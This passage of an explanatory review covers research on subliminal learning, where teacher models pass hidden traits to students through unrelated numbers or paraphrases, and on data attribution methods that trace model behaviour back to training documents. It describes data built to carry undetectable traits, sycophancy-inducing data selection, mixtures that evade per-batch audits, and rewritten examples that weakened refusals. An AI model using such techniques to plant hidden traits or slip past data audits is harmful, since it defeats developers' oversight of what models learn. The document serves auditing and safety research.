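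Numbers are unusual training data, so *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences. Its teachers, again copies of GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Two of the five animal preferences passed strongly to the students. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, the dolphin student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and the eagle student chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by 2 to 3 points, and the rise for owls was not statistically significant.

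The dolphin teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, such as ones calling them vicious bullies. Its student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. Gisler and colleagues found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the paraphrases they checked, which is probably too few to explain the result. No human checked the whole set, though, so a slight difference in tone may have survived.

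### What carries the trait

An early explanation was that some numbers are entangled with some animals, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and vice versa. Later work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues counts against this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi's group removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the model trained on that data still picked up the preference.

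Schrodi's group instead pointed to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a sequence where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write different digits. Only these tokens hold any information about which teacher wrote the sequence, because both teachers would write the same digit everywhere else. In the main test, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer disappeared when the student's training skipped these tokens.

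As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to them can shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in the teacher's activations when it received its cat prompt, and the average change that fine-tuning had made in the student's. The two changes pointed in much the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Resetting the finished student along its own learned direction removed more than half of the preference.

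This also partly explains why preferences for some animals pass to the student and others don't. Across 16 animals, the better a steering vector worked when the researchers added it directly to the original model, the more of the preference the student picked up, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect. Blank and colleagues suggest that preferences rarely pass between different models because a vector for "cats" has side effects on numbers that are peculiar to one model. A student built on another model would not get better at predicting those numbers by adopting its own vector for cats.

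These two accounts are compatible, because the divergence-token account is about where in the data the signal lies and the steering-vector account is about what changes in the student.

Neither account implies that the student learns exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 tests, each of which compared 30 traits, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still came first about 25% of the time, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

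### An artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning saves computing resources by freezing the model's parameters and learning a small correction to them. LoRA writes the correction to a layer as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, which has 16 million parameters, the two matrices contain only 64,000 numbers in total at rank 8. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

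Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at several ranks on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the figure was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained with the prompt but tested without it, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter.

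They also switched the learned correction on and off at individual tokens. In the cat and eagle students, applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. The student's new preference was tied to words that appeared in both training and the test. A tester who left out the system prompt would have concluded that the student had learned almost nothing from the numbers.

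Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning. They also found none with plain gradient descent, and concluded that the effect needs an optimiser such as Adam. Later work shows that neither conclusion holds in general. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. The model is tiny by current standards, but one clear case is enough to show that the effect doesn't require LoRA. Even on the Qwen model, preferences transfer under full fine-tuning when the student trains on hundreds of thousands of sequences instead of 10,000. LoRA seems to make the effect much easier to get with little data.

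Of Nief and colleagues' findings, the dependence on context and settings still holds. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) add some support in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Under the standard recipe, Meta's Llama models learned almost nothing from their teachers' numbers. When they added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, the student did pick up the teacher's preference, perhaps because it could associate the preference with the extra tokens.

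Tang and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule about shared starting points. They compared students with matched controls over thousands of runs. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students had a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. This is more than chance would produce, but so small that an ordinary experiment could easily miss it.

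In these small models, some of the signal was also much easier to find. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answer with each number, then generated new sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open model family. But when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's data, most of the effect disappeared. The share of the effect that a table of counts can capture may therefore vary widely between models.

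### Reading the file with the model's own weights

Hu and colleagues asked which system prompt would make the teacher's numbers most probable. In theory, with unlimited data, no prompt fits better than the one that produced those numbers. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, uses gradients to find a list of numbers that works in place of a prompt. The model then puts this artificial prompt into words, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

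The data were numbers generated by Qwen teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of 20 searches, 18 returned a prompt that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini was given examples from the data and scores for the prompts it proposed, but it never named the right animal in 20 attempts. One of its prompts described a strict solver of number puzzles, which matches the data's appearance fairly well.

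SALVE also recovered the animal from the Llama data, although the usual training on that data had taught the Llama students almost nothing. So whether a trait can be read in the data doesn't show whether a student learned it.

The method has two limits. It uses the weights of the model that trains on the data, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on data deliberately built to carry a trait. But such data can consist of ordinary examples. In one test, they started with 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and used a model to select the 25,000 that best matched a hidden instruction to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that selected them. For almost every model, at least one search produced a prompt from which an auditor could often guess the trait.

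### How much a fragile effect proves

A forum post, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, calls subliminal learning "very brittle" because changing almost any variable in an experiment can remove it. The experiments also use conditions that favour the effect. The student typically trains only on the output of one teacher with a single exaggerated preference, often for ten passes. Real training data mix many sources, most of which share no such preference. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn something readers cannot find in the data, but they don't show that this is common.

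These results still refute one argument made from training logs, that a model can't have learned a trait from its data if nobody can find the trait there. How much this matters depends on how often developers meet the conditions, and they commonly meet one of them. Cloud and colleagues point out that companies routinely train models on the output of earlier versions, which often share a starting point with the student. Hu and colleagues add that researchers have begun to find evidence of similar effects outside purpose-built datasets.

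*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass by a route other than text, through the scores that a language model gives when it judges another model's attempts. The log would contain all of those scores, with no mention of the trait in any of them. When the researchers built a judge with the same preference on a different model, they detected no transfer.

Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where data come from, because the trait may be invisible in the data but obvious in the teacher. If the log records which model wrote each document and graded each attempt, someone can test that model for the trait, for example by asking it about owls.

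## Can data attribution turn a list of documents into a list of causes?

Testing a teacher model for a trait can give reason to suspect everything it wrote, but it doesn't show which documents changed the student. Data attribution methods are meant to identify those documents. They score each training example by how much it contributed to something the finished model does, so a log of millions of documents can be ranked. Much of this work uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's behaviour would change if developers left out one example and trained it again.

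### A retraining that nobody runs

The direct way to measure that change is to retrain without the example, but a million documents would need a million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace all of those runs with a calculation on the finished model:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, q is a query (a text that shows the behaviour of interest), and θ is the finished model's parameters. ∇L(z, θ) and ∇L(q, θ) are the slopes of their losses, as in the earlier formula for a training step. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the query's loss would have risen if z had been missing. A positive score means z supported the behaviour.

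The Hessian accounts for the effect of the remaining data. Removing an example shifts the parameters until the slopes of the remaining examples balance again, and the shift is larger where the loss has little curvature. If the removed example has a slope of 2, a curvature of 10 gives a shift of 0.2, while a curvature of 0.1 gives a shift of 20, before dividing by the number of examples.

Suppose a model's only parameter is its guess at a number, and its loss is half the squared error. With the examples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, training sets the guess to their average, 10. At that guess, the slope of the loss on the example 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that leaving out 30 will change the guess by −20/5 = −4. Retraining without it gives a guess of 5, a change of −5. The estimate is slightly off because the formula calculates the effect of giving the example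 a little less weight and extends it in a straight line to no weight at all. With thousands of examples, the error in this case would be tiny.

The formula has a more serious problem with large networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rarely train language models that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The standard repairs make the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of leaving the example out. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a score as a measure of how strongly the trained model would respond to a little more weight on the example.

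The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For a network with 100 million parameters, it would have 10 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The simplest method, gradient similarity, ignores curvature and compares the gradients of the two texts at the end of training, whereas the sum of gradient steps over a run compares them at every step. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer.

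Even an exact answer might not identify the causes. If a thousand documents state the same fact, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they may be the only reason the model learned it. The effect of removing one document can also be smaller than the random differences between two training runs on the same data.

### Do the scores find the right text?

Earlier tests of data attribution on the text used to train language models from scratch had not checked whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by creating cases where they knew the source of a behaviour. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, then trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. If only the first model answered a query correctly,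 its answer depended on the removed sentences. They then calculated influence scores for the model trained on the full text and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact.

The models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. In the two larger grammar runs, removing a pattern from the training data reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or below for three of the four patterns. In the largest run, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The exception was "there are" with words such as "few", perhaps because the filter missed some examples and the pattern is easy to learn.

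The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on an incorrect version. The subtraction cancels much of what the two versions share. The table compares the best result of the three influence methods for the largest models with the result of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

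| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity word | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
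| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | at most 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same kind | 26% | lower |

Keyword search probably does so well on reflexives because the two versions differ only in a word such as "himself", and almost any sentence containing that word has the pattern. But the search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a network that had learned nothing. A perfect score therefore shows only that the property is easy to find in the text.

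The comparison on facts is somewhat unfair to keyword search. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so a sentence about France alone scores about as well as one that also mentions Paris. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, but the influence scores needed both versions to find reflexives and words such as "anymore". Someone investigating an ordinary model may not have a matched incorrect version, or even know which version is correct.

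The facts were also harder to remove. The model trained on openly licensed texts had learned about 113 of the 601 facts that appeared often enough in its data, and the filtered model failed on only 52 of those. For Wikipedia, the filtered model failed on 261 of about 660 learned facts. Most of the facts survived even though the researchers had removed the sentences they could find that named both entities, along with many that named just one. A few answers improved. For example, with Warsaw removed as a competing answer, the filtered model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital.

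Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared facts with writing style. They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books, then had each write some text. One more training step on the best keyword match for a Wikipedia-style sentence changed the sentence's probability by 159% on average, more than a step on any other method's top choice. For the literary model, a step on the 20 best keyword matches changed the probability by 104%, compared with 471% for 20 examples chosen by the researchers' own method. This suggests that a fact can have one close match in the data, whereas a style is spread over many passages. However, an extra step measures what a text can do to a finished model, and a close match would raise the sentence's probability even if the model had learned nothing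 from it the first time. The researchers did retrain without the top-ranked examples, but only for four literary passages.

### Are the misses mistakes?

For reflexives, at least seven of the ten highest-scoring sentences lacked the pattern. Their high scores could be errors, or the model could have learned the pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of these sentences were related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a later masculine word, "his".

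The results for facts are less clear. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Mentions of a single entity are much more common, and they can help a model that has learned which answers are generally likely. But some of these sentences probably rank highly because the researchers rescaled every sentence's gradient to the same length, so that sentences with unusually large gradients would not dominate. This rescaling gives extra weight to a name in a very short text, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

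A sentence that looks relevant may not have affected the model. Dai and colleagues tested this for 15 grammatical patterns by retraining. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that their filter identified as containing it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and trained again from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. In all five models, accuracy on every pattern fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the best keyword matches lowered accuracy less than removing the most influential sentences.

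Removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. The sentences that served as indirect evidence often had part of the structure being tested. One test checks whether a model gives "themselves" a higher probability than "itself" when a long clause separates the word from its plural subject. An influential sentence for this test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a plural subject and "themselves" but no clause between them.

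Sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. Someone who searched the log for examples of a pattern would therefore miss most of the sentences with the highest scores. For the five patterns common enough to test, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. That comparison is uneven because the sentences with the pattern were a random sample, while the indirect evidence was the most influential available.

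The largest losses generally came on patterns the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removing text may only have shifted the models' preferences about the wording of the test sentences. They also did not check by hand how many examples of each pattern had slipped past their filters. Still, the result is too consistent to dismiss the indirect evidence as noise. For grammar, many of the misses seem to be real causes, at least as a group. Nobody has run the same test on the sentences about Paris that don't mention France.

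Different attribution methods also produce different lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some used gradients or the model's internal states, some used a separate language model to compare texts, and some counted shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. An auditor who reports "the most influential documents" therefore needs to say which method produced the list.

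### One document, many regularities

Even a perfect ranking would not show which regularity in a document the network learned, because each document gets a single score however many regularities it contains. A medical answer in a training set, for example, contains facts about a drug, a polite tone, a habit of using numbered lists and perhaps a dangerous mistake. Its gradient combines the effects of them all.

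Part of the solution is to ask a narrower question about the model's behaviour. Subtracting the influence on an incorrect version does this when the two versions differ in only one respect, but traits such as flattery or cruelty rarely come in matched pairs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure how strongly a concept is present in the model's activations while it processes a text. As with a steering vector, they represent the concept by a direction v in the activations a(x), and calculate its strength as

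strength = v · a(x)

The slopes of this strength then replace the slopes of the query's loss in the influence formula. The resulting score estimates how a training example affected the concept, whatever words the model used to express it.

In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training data by features of a second language model's activations, and compared which groups each method ranked highest. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while the top groups by concept score were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came mostly from the harmful half of the training data.

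Kowal and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, using four data sets that were each half ordinary and half harmful or mistaken examples. In all four, selecting examples by concept score changed the unwanted trait more effectively than selecting them by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could produce a stronger trait than training on everything. On a data set of insecure code, the model trained on the full set had an average malice score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the highest-scoring examples had a score about ten times as high.

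The advantage was smaller on a real collection of conversations with an assistant. A much simpler method did best there. It measures how strongly each training text activates the concept and doesn't use gradients. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The method was about 20 times as fast as influence functions, but it sometimes failed when the training data, such as mathematics with mistakes in it, were about a different subject from the test. Because the method needs no training run, it can predict what a collection might teach, but it can't show what a particular model learned from it.

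Grouping documents by feature comes closer to Tooby and Cosmides's units, which were properties of an environment. But the same ambiguity remains, because a feature can be common in influential documents without being what the model learned from. If wolves and snow always appear together in the training set, the groups for "wolf" and "snow" contain the same photographs and get the same score.

### What sped up a component

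Researchers can also calculate influence scores for one part of a network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, small components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has contained "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. They replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well a head continued repeated patterns, and calculated gradients only for that head's parameters.

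They then repeated part of the training of four small Pythia models. The heads formed later or more weakly when they ignored the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, and sooner when they inserted extra copies of those samples. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, and a person looking for the origins of a useful skill might well have thrown them out as junk. They included computer markup, typeset mathematics and one string of meaningless letters repeated over and over.

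The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the largest model, the gain was 9.8% with text based on the smallest model's samples, but only 2.6% with text based on the largest model's own samples. Because the new text copied only the structure of the originals, these results are better evidence about the regularity behind the effect than a list of documents would be.

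But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential samples, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form. Chen and colleagues call the heads a "collective property" of the data. Repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, so almost any large sample of it would be enough for them to form. The ranking identified the samples that made the heads form faster, but a reader could easily mistake it for a list of samples the heads needed in order to form.

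### Rewriting an example instead of deleting it

Deleting a document removes every regularity in it at once. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the question in each influential example and replaced only the answer. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to say that it can't answer a question, for example because nobody knows the answer or the question assumes something false. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four open models, then retrained the models with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten.

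Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the models in the opposite direction to the one the scores predicted. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them as attempts to answer made the models abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, shows the contrast clearly. One model initially scored 0.937 on a safety test. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal raised the score to 0.947, and doubling them lowered it to 0.924, both the opposite of what was expected. When the researchers rewrote those same examples to discourage refusal, the score fell to 0.514. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.677.

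So the influence scores did identify examples where a new answer would have an unusually large effect. This doesn't show that the original answers had caused the behaviour, because the rewritten answers were new training data, and most of the fall in the safety score also occurred when the researchers chose the examples at random. The experiment does show that the effect of an example depends heavily on which part of it changes. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstaining answers to the same questions, examples that had counted against abstention counted in favour of it.

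Deleting 2.5% of the data had little effect for Luo and colleagues, whereas Dai and colleagues caused large losses by deleting the same proportion. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Luo and colleagues started with already trained models, so the fine-tuning data may only have strengthened behaviors that the models could also have learned from other data. Deletion also worked well for Kowal and colleagues, but they had concentrated the source of the trait in half of a small data set. A failed deletion test is therefore weak evidence that the deleted documents had no effect, because the model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

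### When documents act together

The usual way to score a group of documents is to add up their separate scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule comes from the linear approximation in the formula and doesn't hold for actual retraining. For example, two near-duplicates can each look valuable even though training on both is hardly better than training on one.

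Suppose the loss on some query is ½(θ − 2)², where the model's only parameter, θ, is currently 0. The loss is 2 and its slope is −2. Two identical new documents would each raise θ by 1. On a straight-line estimate, each would lower the loss by 2, for a total of 4, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero. Adding both takes θ to 2 and lowers the loss by only 2.

Heo and colleagues correct this by including the curvature of the query's loss. In the example, the correction is ½ × 2² = 2, which brings the estimated fall of 4 to the right answer. For larger groups, the correction is a sum over all pairs of documents. They show that in a simple classifier, two similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label, but more useful together if their labels differ, because they mark the boundary between the classes. Across six combinations of data set and model, the corrected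 scores tracked the results of retraining substantially better than plain sums did.

This correction still adds up the parameter shifts that each document causes, but documents can also change the direction of the shifts that other documents cause. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some training data linked to a trait had little or no effect when used alone. When they added similar, clean data that had neither the trait nor a feature marking the original data, the model learned to show the trait whenever that feature was present. They saw this in language models and in a small image classifier, including in some experiments that did not involve subliminal learning.

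They suggest that the clean data provide a contrast because they contain the task without the trait. In the original data, the marking feature always occurs together with the general features of the task, so the data don't show which one the trait goes with, and the model tends to associate it with the task. With the clean data included, the marking feature predicts the trait better than the task does.

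A small linear model shows how this could work. Its inputs are a strong cue with a value of 3 and a weak cue with a value of 1, and it multiplies each by a weight that starts at zero. In data set A, both cues are present and the target is 1. In data set B, only the strong cue is present and the target is 0. The last column gives the model's output for the weak cue alone.

| Training data | Weight on strong cue | Weight on weak cue | Output for the weak cue alone |
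|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With A alone, gradient descent puts most of the weight on the strong cue, because its larger value produces a larger gradient. Training on B alone changes nothing, since the model already outputs 0. With both, the model can fit all the examples only by relying entirely on the weak cue.

Adding up separate effects doesn't give the right total. The effects of A and B on their own add up to 0.1, while their true combined effect is 1. Leaving out A lowers the final output by 1, and leaving out B lowers it by 0.9, so the leave-one-out effects add up to 1.9. Both sums are wrong because A has no single effect, contributing 0.1 without B and 1 with it. The curvature correction doesn't help, because this output is linear in the weight on the weak cue and so has no curvature.

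One could use the Shapley value, which averages each data set's effect over every order in which the data sets could be added. That gives 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, which do add up to 1. But these figures don't show that neither data set could have produced the result alone. The calculation also becomes impractical as the number of data sets grows. With 20 data sets there are over a million combinations to train on, and a real log contains millions of documents.

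The evidence from Clarke and colleagues comes from small models and purpose-built data, and the effect weakened or disappeared when the added data had little in common with the original. Nobody knows how often it happens in ordinary training. When it does, an auditor could find nothing wrong with each batch of data on its own and still fail to predict what a model would learn from the mixture. Part of the explanation would lie in documents that show no sign of the trait, which the auditor would have no reason to suspect.

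## Does the trained model itself record which regularities it used?

An auditor who can't trace a behaviour to particular documents still has the finished model. Biologists are used to this, since they have the organism but no record of its ancestors' lives.

Tooby and Cosmides call species "data recording instruments" and argue that adaptations are the most reliable guide to past conditions. Eyes show that there was light, and immune systems show that disease was both present and harmful enough to matter. We learn far less from measuring which animals reproduce best today. They compare it to explaining the Grand Canyon from today's wind direction, which might account for the top 0.02 millimetres of sediment but not for the other 3,000 metres.

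### Enough equations for the unknowns

Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that this sounds circular, because biologists would use adaptations to discover the past and then use that past to discover adaptations. For example, they infer from male sexual jealousy that female infidelity was part of the human past. If jealousy were the only evidence for that infidelity, explaining jealousy as an adaptation to it would not help.

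They answer that the reasoning stops being circular once there are more reliable inferences than unknowns, as with simultaneous equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, but adding x − y = 2 leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. A species has hundreds or thousands of adaptations, and each contains information about a different, overlapping part of the past. For jealousy, bodily adaptations to competition between the sperm of different males are also evidence about how our ancestors mated.

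This works only if the inferences are independent. Adding 2x + 2y = 20 to the first equation would not help. Similarly, if a researcher uses the same story about the past to interpret ten traits, those traits are not ten separate pieces of evidence for the story. The eye is a strong case because anyone can check that its lens focuses light without a theory about the past. The case for jealousy is weaker, since calling it a defence against infidelity already assumes that infidelity was the problem it evolved to solve.

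The developers of a neural network have its training data and every parameter, but they can't tell which rule it follows by looking at billions of parameters. Each output they observe gives an equation that the rule must satisfy. Suppose a model multiplies two cues by unknown weights, a and b, and adds the results. If both cues are 1 in every training example and the output is always 1, even a million examples give only the equation a + b = 1, which doesn't determine either weight. If the model then outputs 0.2 in a test with only the first cue present, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. Moving the coin in CoinRun provided an equation of this kind.

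Unlike people who study extinct ancestors, engineers can make as many new tests as they like. But a real network could respond to countless properties of its input, so the tests can provide more equations than unknowns only for the properties someone has thought to list.

### Swapping the sentence patterns

A cue-conflict test supplies such equations by making cues that agreed during training point to different answers. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) used one to test whether language models rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. If most geography questions in the training data follow one pattern and most food questions follow another, a model could use the pattern as a cue to the subject.

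The researchers created this link themselves by giving each subject area its own sentence pattern, which they filled with pairs of names from facts in Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. They kept the wording neutral so that a word like "located" would not reveal the subject area. One pattern stated that the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples.

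In the test, the model had to supply the second name. Shaib and colleagues used either the subject area's usual pattern or one from another area. They also varied the wording, either by replacing key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or by paraphrasing the whole sentence with different grammar. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

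| Wording | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the pattern lowered the score by 54 points, whereas replacing key words with their opposites lowered it by only one. If the model had only memorised which names go together, it would have done equally well with either pattern. It didn't rely on the pattern alone either, because its score fell to 0.13 when random words were put in the usual pattern. The smallest model's score fell by a similar amount, from 0.93 to 0.42, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop.

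It is less clear that the model was making a mistake. The wording was neutral, so the pattern was the best clue to which fact about Paris the sentence concerned, and a person who had studied the same sentences might have used it too. The antonym scores may not reflect a mistake either. In Shaib and colleagues' example, "Where is Paris undefined?", a helpful reader might assume that the last word was a slip and answer "France". The test shows that the model relied on the pattern, but not that it would do so if the words were more informative.

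The researchers also used tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for fine-tuning, to test models they had not trained. They did not have the exact mix of patterns and tasks in each model's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly when they used that pattern. They then replaced key words with synonyms and compared the scores.

| Model | Tweet sentiment: familiar → unfamiliar | Sentence logic: familiar → unfamiliar |
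|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

These drops are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the sorting could have produced them. Suppose a model finds some instructions clearer than others for reasons unrelated to its training data. It will answer the clear ones correctly, so the researchers will label those patterns familiar, and it will probably also do better on close copies of them. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models. The test was most informative when the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained, so a training log improves such tests but can't replace them.

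### Where a shortcut sits

Engineers can also look inside a network to see how it processes a cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They inserted one actor's name into a few negative film reviews and another's into a few positive ones, then fine-tuned the model to label reviews as positive or negative. The model learned to use the names, and often labelled a positive review as negative if it mentioned the actor whose name had been added to negative reviews.

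To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name and again with an unrelated name. They copied the activations of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the output changed. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, had the largest effect. These heads were in the last layers, where they used information about the name from an early layer to push the model towards a label.

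The researchers then checked how much of the shortcut this circuit explained. The model correctly labelled 83.1% of positive reviews with a random name and 63.5% of those with the bad actor's name. When they kept the random name but copied in the circuit's activations from the run with the bad actor's name, accuracy was 72.1%. The circuit therefore accounted for a little over half of the drop in accuracy, and the rest came through parts of the network they had not identified.

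Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcuts in image networks are spread across layers too. In one data set, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph, and the digit nearly always matched the correct class. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from these images and the others from images with random digits. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the four network designs.

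The blocks' separate contributions didn't sum to their total effect either. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much each block increased the rest of the network's use of the digit, and how much information about the object it lost. In one network, the six contributions summed to 144% of the total effect on the first measure and 11% on the second. As with documents that act together, the effect of one block depends on the others.

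The hybrids also showed that a network can contain the information it needs without using it. A small network called DeiT-Ti misclassified 3.4% of clean test images after clean training and 17.5% after training with the digits. When only its final layer learned from clean images, about four-fifths of the extra errors disappeared. For the most strongly skewed data, this reduction ranged from 67% to 88% across all combinations of network and data set. The earlier layers had kept most of the information about the object, but the original final layer had learned to rely on the digit.

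### Naming a trait nobody told the auditor about

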